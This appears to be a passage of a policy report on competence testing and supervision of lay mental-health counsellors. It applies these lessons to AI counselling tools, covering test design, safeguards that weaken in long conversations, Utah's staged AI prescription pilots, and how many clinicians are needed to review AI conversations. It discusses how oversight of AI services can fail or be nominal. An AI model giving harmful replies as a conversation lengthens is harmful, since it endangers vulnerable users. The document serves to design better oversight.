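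Scoring harmful behaviour separately from competence can show how much of a training gain is only a reduction in harm. In *A mixed methods evaluation of a World Health Organization competency-based training package*, Pedersen, Shrestha and colleagues (2023) tested 150 nurses, obstetricians, community health workers and students in Nepal, Peru and Uganda before and after about 20 hours of training. Before training, 94% did something harmful when the role-play called for an assessment of harm, which includes suicide risk. Afterwards, 30% did. Only nine people, or 6%, reached level 3 or above on this skill and would have passed if the test had decided who could work with suicidal patients. The remaining 64% did nothing harmful but had not learned to do the assessment properly.

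A small programme in Iraq suggests that staff keep improving under supervision after their training course ends. Aram, Silvela and Ventevogel (2026), in *Competency-based training and supervision in group problem management plus*, followed 12 health department staff who worked in refugee camps. Nine behaved harmfully in a role-play before a seven-day course, and eight still did straight after it, although the number of harmful acts had fallen from 50 to 20. By the end of six months of supervision, none of the staff behaved harmfully.

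Neither of these studies had a comparison group, so they can't show that competence-based training works better than ordinary training. In Iraq, the trainees took the same kind of test five times, and supervisors chose practice topics based on the previous results, so familiarity with the test may explain some of the progress. The finding about timing is still useful. Most of the group would have failed a pass-or-fail test on the last day of the course, and without such a test they would have gone straight to seeing patients.

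### Whether role-play scores predict work with patients

A role-play lasts 10 or 15 minutes, an actor plays the patient, and the trainee knows it is a test. The Ethiopian schizophrenia programme is one of the few in which researchers used the same scale in role-plays and then with real patients. *Like a doctor, like a brother* reports 30 ratings of role-plays during training and 55 ratings of home visits over the following year.

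The ten workers ranked in broadly the same order on home visits in the second half of the year as they had in training role-plays. The worker with the lowest role-play average, 2.06 out of 3, also scored lowest on the visits, and one of the two who tied for first in training scored highest. But the programme's own supervisors, who also helped rate the role-plays, rated the visits, and their expectations may have influenced the scores. The gap between workers had also nearly closed, with averages from 2.80 to 2.97, so the early scores were a better guide to who would be best than to who would be good enough.

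Role-play can also underrate trainees. *From engagement to competency* reports that trainees in a New Delhi autism programme had never come across role-play as a form of assessment, and some performed below their ability, so the programme also rated a recorded practice session. *Common elements-based nurturing care intervention to improve mother–infant responsive interaction* describes a trial in Pakistan that rated facilitators live with practice families and let only those above an ENACT threshold deliver the treatment. This is more realistic than using an actor, but the practice cases were women without distress, which makes the test easier.

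It's less clear that a higher score means a better counsellor. *Exploring the delivery of empathic care in task-shared settings*, also from Pakistan, found no significant correlation between lay therapists' ENACT totals and a separate measure of their empathy, even though empathy is one of the things ENACT rates. Among professional therapists, *Quality of cognitive-behavioural therapy in routine psychiatric care* cites meta-analyses in which the correlation between competence and patients' outcomes ranged from almost zero to 0.38, the highest being for cognitive behavioural therapy for depression. At that highest correlation, competence accounts for about 14% of the variation in outcomes.

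A role-play test is therefore a sensible way to screen out people who would do harm, but it is poor at predicting whose patients will recover. Programmes should probably put more weight on the level 1 behaviours than on the difference between levels 3 and 4.

### Limits on the task

The tests can be short partly because the job is narrow. Most lay counsellors deliver one treatment from a manual. In the South African trial, the manual is on a tablet and covers ten home sessions and a later booster. The main treatment is behavioural activation, which helps people do more of the things that lift their mood. The trial team chose it partly because it doesn't require complex counselling skills.

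Counsellors in the South African trial don't have to diagnose anyone. Women enter the trial based on their score on a depression questionnaire, and a health care provider decides whether they need medication. The trial also keeps the most dangerous cases away from its counsellors by excluding women who have severe psychiatric illness, a drug or alcohol disorder, or suicidal thoughts with a specific plan and the means to carry it out.

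Excluding a patient from a delegated treatment protects her only if someone else will treat her. *Feasibility of a Low-Intensity Task-Shared Intervention for Common Mental Disorders* (Nadkarni, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in India of a six-to-eight-session treatment for women whose husbands were violent. The team thought the treatment too light for severe cases, so it excluded any woman whose husband had tried to choke or burn her, or had used or threatened to use a weapon, in the past six months. It also excluded women who had suffered more than six violent incidents in that time. In Goa, staff referred the excluded women to other services. The rural district of Mehsana had no such services, and the limit on incidents would have shut out many of the women who most needed help, so the team dropped that limit there but kept the exclusion for severe violence.

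That seems like the right decision, but it shifted the risk from enrolment to the sessions. Counsellors at both sites asked about suicide, self-harm and escalating violence every week, because a woman safe enough to join might no longer be safe a month later.

### Testing an AI counselling tool

Each of these checks has a rough equivalent for AI. In place of an exam, clinicians can write test cases, each with a message or short conversation and a list of what an acceptable reply must and must not contain. Developers can run these thousands of times at low cost, but each case usually tests only one reply. In the equivalent of a role-play, a person or another language model plays a patient with a life history and replies to the tool over many turns.

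In *Evaluating the Quality of Psychotherapy Conversational Agents*, Sobowale and Humphrey (2025) tested by hand the four most popular therapy chatbots in OpenAI's GPT Store, where members of the public publish customised versions of ChatGPT. In June 2024, each researcher talked to every chatbot twice, once as a man with depression and once as a woman whose depression was linked to childbirth. They then answered yes-or-no questions from a 34-item framework and averaged the answers in each section to give a score from 0 to 1.

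The chatbots scored 0.83 to 1 for conversational ability and 0.67 to 0.75 for monitoring and risk. Human trainees show a similar pattern: in the Ethiopian role-plays, the workers averaged 2.85 out of 3 for non-verbal communication and 1.55 for risk assessment. In both cases rapport seems to come more easily than safety, so a tester learns little about a chatbot's dangers from a short, pleasant conversation with it.

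The framework also has the same weakness as the original ENACT total. One section averages questions about unsafe recommendations with questions about privacy policies and data collection, so a chatbot with a clear privacy policy could give dangerous advice and still get a respectable score. EQUIP's rule would work better here, because one harmful reply would fail the tool on that skill, whatever else it did well.

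Someone also has to decide what counts as harmful, and clinicians often disagree about serious cases, as OpenAI's reviewers did. If a tool or an automated evaluator matched one clinician on 95% of such cases, it might only have learned that clinician's preferences. Test writers can avoid some of this disagreement by asking narrower questions, such as whether the reply named a method of suicide or asked if the person was safe. They can also exclude cases on which clinicians disagree from the pass mark and study them separately.

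Role limits are harder to enforce for a chatbot than for a person. A lay counsellor in Goa can't write prescriptions and isn't trained to diagnose. A language model was trained on a great deal of psychiatric text and can produce a plausible diagnosis for anyone who asks. Its limit is usually just an instruction in the system prompt, so it needs testing. Sobowale and Humphrey checked whether the chatbots claimed to be medical, and asked them, "Are you my friend?" A thorough test would also have the simulated patient press the chatbot, for example by asking three times whether to stop taking lithium.

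Screening is also weaker for AI tools. The South African trial can turn away a woman with a suicide plan because a trained person assesses her first and a psychologist is available. Anyone can open a general chatbot. A purpose-built tool can start with a questionnaire, but a user in a place like Mehsana, with nowhere else to go, has a strong reason to answer it untruthfully.

### Long conversations

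There is little direct evidence on whether a tool that passes these tests behaves well with real users over weeks, and some reason to doubt it. In *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and can weaken as a conversation grows. The model might correctly give a suicide hotline when a user first mentions intent but, many messages later, write something the safeguards should have prevented.

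Common test designs would miss this. Sobowale and Humphrey typically saved the suicidal statement for the end of the conversation so that it wouldn't affect the chatbot's answers on other items. That is reasonable for scoring those items, but it leaves out how the chatbot handles the risk as the conversation continues. A real user may say the statement was a joke, change the subject, and return to suicide an hour later in vaguer words. Simulated patients can do the same if testers write it into the scripts and let the conversations run to hundreds of messages.

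Researchers could adapt the Ethiopian study's approach to check whether an AI tool's weaknesses with simulated patients match its weaknesses in real conversations. They would score the tool with simulated patients before release, then score a sample of its real conversations on the same scale. The study's 85 ratings of ten human workers provided only tentative evidence, but an AI service that keeps transcripts could collect many times that number in a week. Until a developer does this, a good test score is best treated the way a Goa trainee's exam result was, as a reason to allow closely supervised work.

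### Re-testing after updates

An AI tool may get a new model or system prompt within a month of passing a competence test, whereas a counsellor remains the same person. The chatbots in the GPT Store test ran on GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced. Their scores therefore apply to a combination of model and instructions that users no longer encounter, even if the instructions are unchanged.

Developers should retest the tool after every change to the model or the prompt. They should use the old cases, to see whether anything has become worse, and some new ones that nobody used while adjusting the tool. Without the new cases, the tool may pass because its developer tuned it to the test.

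Each case also needs many runs, because replies vary. Suppose an update causes a fault in 5% of replies to one kind of message. Ten runs of a case with that kind of message have a 60% chance of missing the fault, and it takes about 60 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. With 200 cases, that comes to 12,000 conversations, which would take a reviewer at the invented service 200 working days to read. In practice, an automated evaluator has to do most of the scoring, while clinicians check the failures and a sample of the passes.

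Running a full set of tests like this after every small edit to a prompt would be excessive. A developer could run a short set on the most dangerous situations after each edit and save the full set for a new model. Clinics that buy a tool may not know that it has changed, so they should at least require the company to tell them before an update and to send them the new test results.

### Staged independence in Utah

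Even a careful test leaves uncertainty, so the Goa programme let people work under close supervision and loosened it as they proved competent. Utah is trying something similar with AI that renews prescriptions. A state office can temporarily suspend certain rules for a company while monitoring the results. The office made an earlier agreement of this kind with ElizaChat to explore AI in mental health, as Government Technology reports, but the prescription pilots have the most explicit stages.

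In January 2026 Utah signed an agreement with Doctronic, a company whose AI renews existing prescriptions from a list of about 190 drugs. According to Healthesystems, doctors check the renewals of the first 250 patients before they go to a pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, doctors review every decision afterwards. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) also gives the figure as 250 patients, but Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026), citing Politico, reports it as the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug. The difference is important because if 250 patients each renewed one drug, doctors would check fewer than two renewals per drug on average.

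A psychiatric pilot followed in March, with a company called Legion Health. Its AI can renew non-controlled maintenance drugs such as common antidepressants. It can't diagnose, start a treatment, change a dose or switch drugs, as TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* reports. It must pass the patient to a clinician if it detects suicidality, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy, or if the patient asks. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy sets three stages:

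1. A doctor reviews each of the first 250 requests before the prescription goes out, and must agree with the AI more than 98% of the time.
2. Doctors review the next 1,000 requests afterwards, and agreement must be above 99%.
3. After that, doctors review a random sample each month.

The AI can have at most four disagreements in the first stage and nine in the second. An AI with a true agreement rate of 97% would have about a 13% chance of passing the first stage, and one with a rate of 99% would have about an 89% chance, so the first stage is fairly good at stopping a mediocre system. But the two stages together can't rule out rare serious errors. Even if doctors found none in all 1,250 requests, the true rate could be as high as about one in 400.

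Overall agreement is also the wrong measure if nearly every request is fine. Suppose doctors would refuse one request in 100. A system that approved everything would agree with them 99% of the time and would probably pass the first stage, even though it missed every patient the check is meant to find. Legion has to report how many renewals it accepts and refuses, which helps, but it would be better for Utah to set a separate limit on wrongly approved renewals, much as EQUIP scores harmful behaviour separately.

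Doctors and AI can also agree because they lack the same information. Doctronic can work from a record of the drugs pharmacies have dispensed. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) notes that a full health record might include, for example, a new diagnosis of bipolar disorder, which matters for a patient on common antidepressants. The memorandum still recommends that Doctronic only encourage patients to share their records. It argues that the state has already removed the riskiest drugs from the list and that many human prescribers also work from limited records. It also proposes removing more heart-rhythm drugs from the list and adding screening questions for blood thinners, so the limits on the task were still changing four months into the pilot.

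The early results are reassuring but modest. About three months in, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents and had no robust evidence of benefit, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that after five months, doctors had agreed with the AI in most cases. But Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes that the sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors. The state has since begun an independent review. In August 2026, Doctronic was still in its first phase.

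Those results come from a period when a doctor had to approve every renewal. In April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the Doctronic agreement only after it was made, and called for the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026), on the grounds that a doctor reviews every refill decision. That is a good answer for the first phase, but it will not apply in the later ones, when the AI's renewals would reach the pharmacy before a doctor had seen them. In October Utah approved three more pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medication without human review, according to *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026).

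Counselling would need different stages, because a distressed person in the middle of a conversation can't wait a few hours for a doctor the way a prescription renewal can. A developer could begin with a small group of low-risk patients who each have a clinician, and have clinicians read every conversation the same day. Wider access would depend on how many harmful replies the clinicians found, with those involving suicide risk counted separately. If the developer changed the model, the tool would return to the first stage.

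## Supervision ratios, frequency and layers

Once counsellors begin seeing patients, a programme has to decide how many of them each supervisor can oversee and how often they should meet. Nobody has established an ideal number for either. Kemp and colleagues found no evidence for a best frequency, whether weekly, monthly or yearly, or a best length of meeting. They cite research on community health workers in which the quality of supervision mattered more than its frequency.

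Published reports often leave out details that would help settle the matter. Kemp and colleagues cite a review in which just over half of the trials described how supervision worked. Kasujja and colleagues recorded the frequency, format and tools of supervision in the East African studies they reviewed, but not how many counsellors each supervisor had. Around half of those studies did not report how often supervision took place.

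### Arrangements in practice

Reported ratios range from one supervisor for two counsellors to one for well over a hundred workers. The smallest group is in *A Guided Internet-Based Problem-Solving Intervention Delivered Through Smartphones for Secondary School Pupils*, the plan for an Indian trial. A psychologist would meet two lay counsellors each week and go through their participants one by one.

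In Kerala, experienced lay workers have taken over much of the specialist's role. *Design and Evaluation of Peer Supervision for Community Mental Health Workers* (Pallikkuth, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) describes two such workers who each supervised six less experienced colleagues. They had prepared through six years of supervised field work and three years of training in supervision under a senior psychologist. The plan was to meet each colleague for at least an hour a week, but the least anyone received was 12 one-hour sessions in six months, or about one a fortnight.

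Each clinical supervisor at Shamiri, a Kenyan programme whose lay providers lead group sessions, oversees about ten providers, according to *Automated Fidelity Monitoring of Lay-Delivered Mental Health Interventions Using Large Language Models*. The Lagos State programme has far fewer specialists for its size. Adewuya, Ola and colleagues (2026) report in *Government-led scale-up of task-shifted mental health services in Lagos State, Nigeria* that five district psychiatrists each covered about 10 to 15 health centres. The programme trained 885 other workers, or 177 for each psychiatrist.

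England's NHS Talking Therapies, a public service for depression and anxiety, sets supervision hours nationally. Like lay counsellors, its low-intensity practitioners deliver brief treatments to large numbers of patients, but they complete an accredited course and join a professional register. NHS England's *NHS talking therapies manual* (2018) requires them to have individual supervision meetings about cases and group meetings about skills.

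| Programme | Supervisor | Number supervised | Time | Format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India, school trial | Psychologist | 2 lay counsellors | About 1 hour a week | Group |
| Goa, expert-led stage | Expert in the treatment | 4 or 5 lay counsellors | Up to 90 minutes a week | Group, with one recorded session played in full |
| Kerala | Experienced lay worker | 6 lay workers | At least 1 hour a week each (planned) | Individual |
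| Kenya, Shamiri | Registered supervisor with a psychology degree | About 10 lay providers | 1 hour a week | Feedback and peer learning |
| Kenya, family therapy | Local supervisor, whom psychologists advise weekly | Not reported | After each counselling session | In person |
| Rwanda, family programme | Graduate in psychology or social work | All volunteers in one small area, number not reported | Weekly contact (intended) and a monthly group | In person and by phone |
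| Lagos | District psychiatrist | 10 to 15 health centres | Monthly group for nurses and community health workers | On site and by WhatsApp |
| England, low-intensity practitioners | Trained supervisor | 1 at a time, and up to 12 in the skills group | 1 hour a week alone and 1 hour a fortnight in the group | Individual and group |

Nearly all of this supervision takes place after the session, but a few programmes have someone present while counsellors work. In a Kenyan school study in the Kasujja review, a member of the research team was at the school each day, and lay providers could call that person over during a group. *Principles for delivery of youth lay counsellor programs* describes a pilot in Botswana where a partner trained in mental health first aid was on site and could pass difficult cases to a professional on a rota. On-site support can change the patient's care that day, but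 it occupies the supervisor for as long as the counsellors are working, and one supervisor can cover only so many sessions at once.

### Counsellors, cases and minutes

A ratio of counsellors to supervisors says little about how closely anyone looks at a patient's care. That also depends on how many cases each counsellor has and how long the supervisor spends on them. Suppose, for illustration, that every counsellor has 20 current patients:

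| | Six counsellors, one hour each | Ten counsellors, one hour together |
|---|---|---|
| Counsellors per supervisor | 6 | 10 |
| Cases per supervisor | 120 | 200 |
| Supervision per case each week | 3 minutes | 18 seconds |

The two columns differ by less than a factor of two in the number of counsellors, but by a factor of ten in the time per case. The left-hand column resembles the plan in Kerala. The right-hand column would resemble Shamiri if all ten providers met together, although Shamiri's supervisors also manage the more serious cases themselves, so those patients get more attention than the average.

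NHS England recommends at least 20 to 30 minutes per participant in groups that review some of everyone's cases. At that rate, ten counsellors would need to meet for more than three hours. The groups in Goa dealt with the shortage of time by concentrating on one counsellor at a time. Singla and colleagues report that the recordings averaged 43 minutes, so listening took up about half of the longest meetings. During the internship, each counsellor's work was reviewed roughly once a month. The expert got to know one session very well but probably had little time for the other patients.

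England's rules put more weight on covering everyone. Supervisors have to review risk for all patients, including those neither they nor the practitioner would have chosen to discuss. The University of East Anglia's *Norwich Medical School IAPT supervision guidance* says every case should be reviewed within two to four weeks. For a practitioner with 40 current patients, an hour of supervision a week allows six minutes per patient over a four-week cycle, or three minutes over a two-week cycle. Most reviews therefore have to be brief, but even a quick look at a questionnaire score can show that someone is getting worse.

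The manual also lets part-time staff have shorter meetings but not less frequent ones. That seems right, because the gap between meetings determines how long a mistake can go unnoticed. Part-time practitioners have fewer patients to discuss, but those patients can deteriorate just as quickly.

In Lagos, workers decide when to ask for help. Over six months, each district's WhatsApp group received an average of 34 clinical questions a month, and the median wait for an answer was under four hours. In a typical month, workers in each district started treating about 150 patients. Even if every question concerned a different new patient, the workers asked about fewer than one in four. Adewuya and colleagues report that the share of health centres holding weekly case reviews rose from 13% to 92% by the end. Those reviews should have caught some of the other patients, but the health centres supplied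 the figure themselves. Answering questions on request lets one psychiatrist support many people, but the psychiatrist doesn't hear about patients the workers don't think to ask about.

### The apprenticeship model

Many programmes save specialist time by putting another person between the specialist and the counsellor. The best-documented version is the apprenticeship model, which began with researchers at Johns Hopkins University. It has three roles. Counsellors treat patients, local supervisors oversee the counsellors, and trainers from outside the area, usually experts in the treatment, support the supervisors. Kemp and colleagues list five steps:

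1. The programme selects counsellors and supervisors.
2. The trainers teach them the treatment.
3. The trainees practise in small groups.
4. Counsellors take on more of the work while supervisors watch and give feedback.
5. Counsellors, supervisors and trainers solve problems together as they arise.

After training, a counsellor typically discusses cases with a local supervisor each week, and the supervisor presents some of them to the trainer. Suppose a programme has 24 counsellors and wants each to have an hour of supervision a week. A specialist trainer who met each of them individually would need 24 hours. If four local supervisors each take six counsellors, and the specialist spends an hour with each supervisor, the specialist needs only four hours. The programme now provides 28 hours of supervision a week instead of 24, but 24 of those hours come from local supervisors, who are easier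 to find and cheaper to employ.

Five of the ten trials in *Lay Counselor Delivery of Trauma-Focused Cognitive Behavioral Therapy (TF-CBT)* used this model, and local supervisors led the supervision in six. Some of these supervisors were lay counsellors who had done well in training or in an earlier study, so a programme can recruit supervisors from among its own counsellors. In one trial, the experts' meetings with the supervisors focused more on patients' safety and practical arrangements as the supervisors gained experience.

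Supervision can also decrease as counsellors improve. *Challenges and opportunities for implementation and dissemination of a task-sharing counselling intervention* describes a South African programme in which a supervisor sat in on all eight sessions of the treatment until the counsellor was competent, then switched to weekly group meetings. A supervisor could manage only a few new counsellors this way but a much larger number of experienced ones, so a single ratio for the whole programme would give beginners too little supervision or experienced counsellors more than they need.

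The main drawback of layers is that information gets lost on the way up. Suppose, for illustration, that counsellors mention 80% of their serious problems to the local supervisor, and the supervisor passes on 80% of those to the trainer. The trainer then learns of 64%. Recordings help because a supervisor can check the counsellor's account against what the patient and counsellor said. *A Supervision Framework for Task-Shared Mental Health Workers* (Rabie, Poudyal and colleagues, 2023) describes a South African trial for women with HIV and a history of sexual trauma in which the supervisor listens to a random tenth of the recordings, plus any that the health workers want to discuss. The workers also fill in a checklist after every session, which the supervisor can compare with the recording.

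Supervisors also need someone to correct them, because a supervisor who misunderstands the treatment could pass that misunderstanding on to every counsellor they supervise. In Goa, the expert supervisors had monthly supervision from international specialists, and NHS England expects supervisors to discuss their supervisory work with colleagues.

### From trial to public service

When research funding ends, programmes often lose their outside trainer first. One academic told Kemp and colleagues that in the long run "things fall apart to a certain degree", because the supervisor had been the lead researcher or someone on a temporary contract. Several interviewees had assumed that specialists could visit every site at least once a month, but then found the distances too great.

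*A collaborative care package for depression comorbid with chronic physical conditions* (Petersen, Selohilwe and colleagues, 2022) provides a rare comparison of the same model in two South African districts. The programme's designers developed it with health managers in the Dr Kenneth Kaunda district, then took it to neighbouring Bojanala, which has more than twice the population and longer distances between clinics. Bojanala had no public psychologists available to supervise the counsellors, so the project had to hire graduates to do it. Much of the supervision moved online or relied on recordings.

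| | Dr Kenneth Kaunda | Bojanala |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly group supervision | Face to face | Mostly online |
| Supervision during sessions | Psychologists, trainee psychologists or psychological counsellors | Psychological counsellors only |
| Counsellors' attendance at group supervision | 79% | 88% |
| Average fidelity | 71% (11 counsellors) | 61% (7 counsellors) |
| Average sessions per referred patient | 3.61 | 1.55 |

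Counsellors in Bojanala attended more of their supervision meetings but followed the treatment less closely, so attendance alone would have made Bojanala's supervision look better. Petersen and colleagues plausibly suggest that face-to-face support explains the difference. But the programme had not planned the Bojanala service with local managers, its counsellors heard about a great deal of rape and violence, and the fidelity scores come from only 18 people. Any of these could explain part of the gap.

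Some programmes plan to reduce supervision once the trial is over. One of the trauma therapy trials planned to move from weekly to monthly meetings, with fewer in person. When treatment consists of eight weekly sessions, a supervisor who meets counsellors monthly has about two chances to discuss each patient before treatment ends. This may be enough for counsellors who have delivered the treatment for years, but it's a poor arrangement for new ones, and one trial had high counsellor turnover, according to the review.

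Lagos went further than most towards making supervision permanent. The state put the five psychiatrists on its own payroll, so their jobs didn't depend on a grant. The project still paid for the lay counsellors and for the phone data and moderation behind the WhatsApp groups. Adewuya and colleagues rated this digital support, the cheapest part of the system, as at high risk when project funding stopped. The trial that Rabie and colleagues describe would be even harder to expand, because three psychologists share its supervision in a country with about one psychologist per 100,000 people.

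Kemp and colleagues recommend that health services write supervision into specialists' job descriptions, with a target for how many workers each one supervises. This would help specialists protect time for it. But a target that counts only workers also gives a busy specialist a reason to accept 30 of them and phone each for five minutes a month.

### How many reviewers an AI service needs

The number of counsellors per supervisor is a crude measure for people and a useless one for AI, because a model counts as one counsellor however many conversations it holds. If a company appoints one clinician to supervise a model that holds 10,000 conversations a day, the ratio is one to one, which looks better than any ratio in Kenya or Goa. It would still be one to one if the service grew to a million conversations a day.

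For an AI counselling tool, the amount of work depends on the number of conversations and on how many of them someone reads:

reviewers needed = conversations per day × share reviewed ÷ (conversations read per hour × hours of reading per day)

The invented service has 10,000 conversations a day, and a reviewer reads ten an hour for six hours. Reading everything would take 1,000 hours a day, or about 167 reviewers. A 1% sample would take ten hours, or two reviewers with some time to spare. These are the people on duty on a given day. If the service runs all year and each reviewer works 220 days, it has to employ more:

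| Share reviewed | Hours of reading per day | Reviewers on duty | Reviewers employed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 | 167 | 277 |
| 40% | 400 | 67 | 111 |
| 10% | 100 | 17 | 28 |
| 1% | 10 | 2 | 3 |

The result depends as much on the reading rate as on the share reviewed. Ten conversations an hour allows six minutes for each, which is reasonable for a short exchange. A conversation with hundreds of messages might take half an hour. If every conversation were that long, the service would need nine reviewers on duty for the 1% sample and more than 800 to read everything. A company can make its staffing look adequate just by assuming that reviewers read quickly. The formula also leaves out the staff who respond to alerts, who must be available whenever people are using the service.

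By comparison, a human counsellor who sees five patients a day, five days a week, and has England's weekly hour of individual supervision gets 2.4 minutes of supervision per session. To match that average across all AI conversations, the invented service would need 67 reviewers on duty, reading 40% of the conversations. Reading a 1% sample would average less than four seconds per conversation.

This doesn't prove that an AI service needs 67 reviewers, because much of the practitioner's hour is spent on teaching and emotional support, which the model doesn't need, and a fault in one AI conversation can reveal something about thousands of others. How much a small sample can detect is a statistical question that can't be settled with a staffing ratio. But a company that reads 1% of conversations should not tell its customers that the tool is supervised as closely as a human practitioner.

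Layers could save specialist time in an AI service as they do in the apprenticeship model. In a human-on-the-loop design, trained reviewers could read the flagged conversations and the random sample, and pass only the hardest to senior clinicians. If reviewers read 1,000 conversations a day and passed on 5% of them, the senior clinicians would have 50 to read. At 15 minutes each, that would take 12.5 hours, or the daily work of a little over two clinicians. Information would again be lost, though, because the clinicians would never see a case that both the software and the reviewers had missed. They should therefore spend some of their time on conversations that nobody has flagged, just as Rabie's supervisor picks recordings at random.

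### What a rule on AI supervision should count

A law requiring one licensed clinician for every AI counselling tool would put no limit on a tool's size. A law requiring one for every 5,000 conversations a day would give the invented service two clinicians, but it wouldn't specify what they had to do. They could spend the day in meetings, or supervise four other products at the same time, and still comply.

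Requiring them to review every conversation wouldn't solve this either. Two clinicians working six hours each could open all 10,000 records by spending about four seconds on each. The company could then truthfully report that a clinician had opened every conversation, even though they had read almost none of them. The ratio would have helped to disguise this nominal sign-off.

It makes more sense to set the requirement as supervision time, as some English training programmes already do for people. Tavistock and Portman (2025), an NHS trust in London, expects supervisors of trainee children's wellbeing practitioners to have funding for one day per trainee, so each additional trainee requires another day. The time covers tasks including weekly individual supervision and group review of video recordings. An equivalent rule for AI would require more hours of review as the number of conversations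 grew.

Hours can still be wasted, so a regulator would also need records of how reviewers spent them:

- The number of conversations that reviewers read in full, and how long they took over each. A median of ten seconds would give the game away.
- How the service chose the conversations. If reviewers read only what software has flagged, they learn little about the faults that software misses.
- The delay between a conversation and its review.
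- The version of the model behind each conversation.
- What the company changed as a result.

Software could record most of this automatically. The company would still control the records, so a regulator would have to audit some of them.

Cases per clinician is a more useful measure when a tool is linked to a treating clinician, but it must also account for how much patients use the tool. If 50 patients each have four conversations a week, a clinician who reads ten an hour would need 20 hours to read them all, about half a working week. A clinic that assigned the tool without freeing any of that time would in practice be relying on software to decide what the clinician saw.

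Writing a particular supervision ratio into law would be premature. Task-sharing programmes have not established a safe ratio for human counsellors in two decades of work, and there is even less reason to think that one ratio would be safe for all AI tools. Regulators could begin by making companies publish their conversation volumes, reading times and review hours. Researchers could then compare services that review different shares of their conversations. Such comparisons have been very difficult for human counsellors because so many published trials do not report their supervision ratios.

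## Monitoring what counsellors and AI tools say

Review hours are useful only if the supervisor can find out what the counsellor or the AI tool said to the patient. Supervisors of lay counsellors can ask them what was said, collect a checklist, sit in on a session or listen to a recording. Eight of the ten trials in *Lay Counselor Delivery of Trauma-Focused Cognitive Behavioral Therapy (TF-CBT)* described how they checked whether counsellors delivered the therapy as intended, and together they used all four methods.

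### What each source misses

The counsellor's own account costs almost nothing to collect and includes what no recording can capture, such as which moment in the session worried her. But she can report only what she noticed, and people tend to judge their own work kindly. *A Case for Leveraging Generative AI to Expand and Enhance Training* (Lawrence, Wiltsey Stirman and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which the vast majority of therapists considered themselves well above average and reported implausibly high rates of improvement among their clients. The lay counsellors in Goa also gave their own sessions higher average scores than experts did.

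A checklist makes a counsellor's account of a session more systematic. In South Africa's Insika Yomama trial, counsellors complete one for every module of the treatment. This should reveal a skipped step, but a tick beside "agreed on homework" doesn't show whether the counsellor worked out a realistic plan with the patient or read out an instruction as the patient was leaving. A checklist of what counsellors should do also doesn't record cruel remarks.

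Live observers can see a patient's face, or a mother-in-law listening from the next room. Lawrence and colleagues cite evidence that feedback during a session improves trainees' competence and their relationships with clients. They say such feedback is rare because it takes two workers to treat one patient. Counsellors presumably behave better when a supervisor is in the room, so a good observed session may not be typical.

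Recordings come closest to an independent account of an ordinary session, but a supervisor needs most of an hour to hear one, and patients have to agree to be recorded. Two linked trials known as SHARE, in which local mothers treated depression in pregnant women and new mothers, dealt with this differently. *The effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of the peer-delivered Thinking Healthy Programme* (Sikander, Lazarus and colleagues, 2015) sets out the plans for both trials.

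In India, the team would record every session, and experts would rate 5% of them, chosen to cover every counsellor and different sessions of the treatment. About 140 women would receive 6 to 14 sessions each, so the experts would rate about 42 to 98 recordings, or roughly one to four from each of the 25 to 40 counsellors. That is probably enough to notice a counsellor who habitually lectures her patients, but not to catch one who mishandles a single disclosure of violence.

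In Pakistan, women in the pilot did not find recording acceptable, so the team left it out of the trial. Supervisors would instead score counsellors on a competency checklist during role-plays and observed sessions in the field. They would also have logbooks with the date, time and length of each session, which could reveal visits that were too short. To find out what a counsellor had said in an unobserved session, supervisors would have to ask about it.

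Insika Yomama records sessions only when the participant consents. If women in danger at home are more likely to refuse, the recordings will contain too few of the sessions where a mistake would matter most. Rochat and colleagues combine checklists, recordings, visits and weekly supervision so that they depend less on any one source. An independent assessor also scores a sample of the recordings, a sensible precaution because supervisors may overrate counsellors they trained themselves.

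### Peer ratings in Goa

Experts' time limits how many recordings a programme can use, so the Goa programme tested whether counsellors could rate each other. Singla and colleagues collected ratings of 189 sessions by 19 lay therapists. A group listened to a whole recording, and then each peer and the expert scored it separately on a scale from 0 (not done) to 4 (excellent). The therapist had already scored her own session. These are the average scores for skills specific to the depression treatment:

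| | Internship | Pilot | Start of trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 38 | 30 | 29 |
| Experts' average | 1.76 | 1.91 | 2.21 |
| Peers' average | 2.00 | 2.20 | 2.32 |
| Published gap | −0.24 | −0.30 | −0.12 |

The peers rated sessions more generously than the experts throughout, but the gap was statistically significant only in the first two stages, not the third. For the programme's other treatment, for harmful drinking, the gap shrank from −0.16 to −0.08. Singla and colleagues conclude that lay therapists can learn to assess each other's sessions as well as experts do.

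The figures do not quite support that. A gap can stop being statistically significant either because it has closed or because there are too few sessions to measure it well. The published test result for the third stage implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.32 to +0.08, so the true gap could still have been as large as in the pilot.

Even identical averages would not show that peers and experts agreed about particular sessions. If an expert scores three sessions 1, 2 and 3, and a peer scores them 3, 2 and 1, both average 2, but the peer has given the highest score to the session the expert scored lowest. The published reliability figures measure agreement among peers (about 0.61 to 0.62, where 1 is perfect) and among experts (0.60 to 0.64, from 44 sessions), but not between peers and experts. The experts agreed with each other only moderately, so their ratings were not a very firm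 standard.

The spread of the scores is more worrying for safety. For general counselling skills in the third stage, the standard deviation was 0.50 for the experts' scores and 0.24 for the peers'. The experts' lowest score was 1.60, and the peers' lowest was 2.08. If the programme had investigated every session that scored below 2, the experts' scores would have triggered at least one investigation and the peers' scores none.

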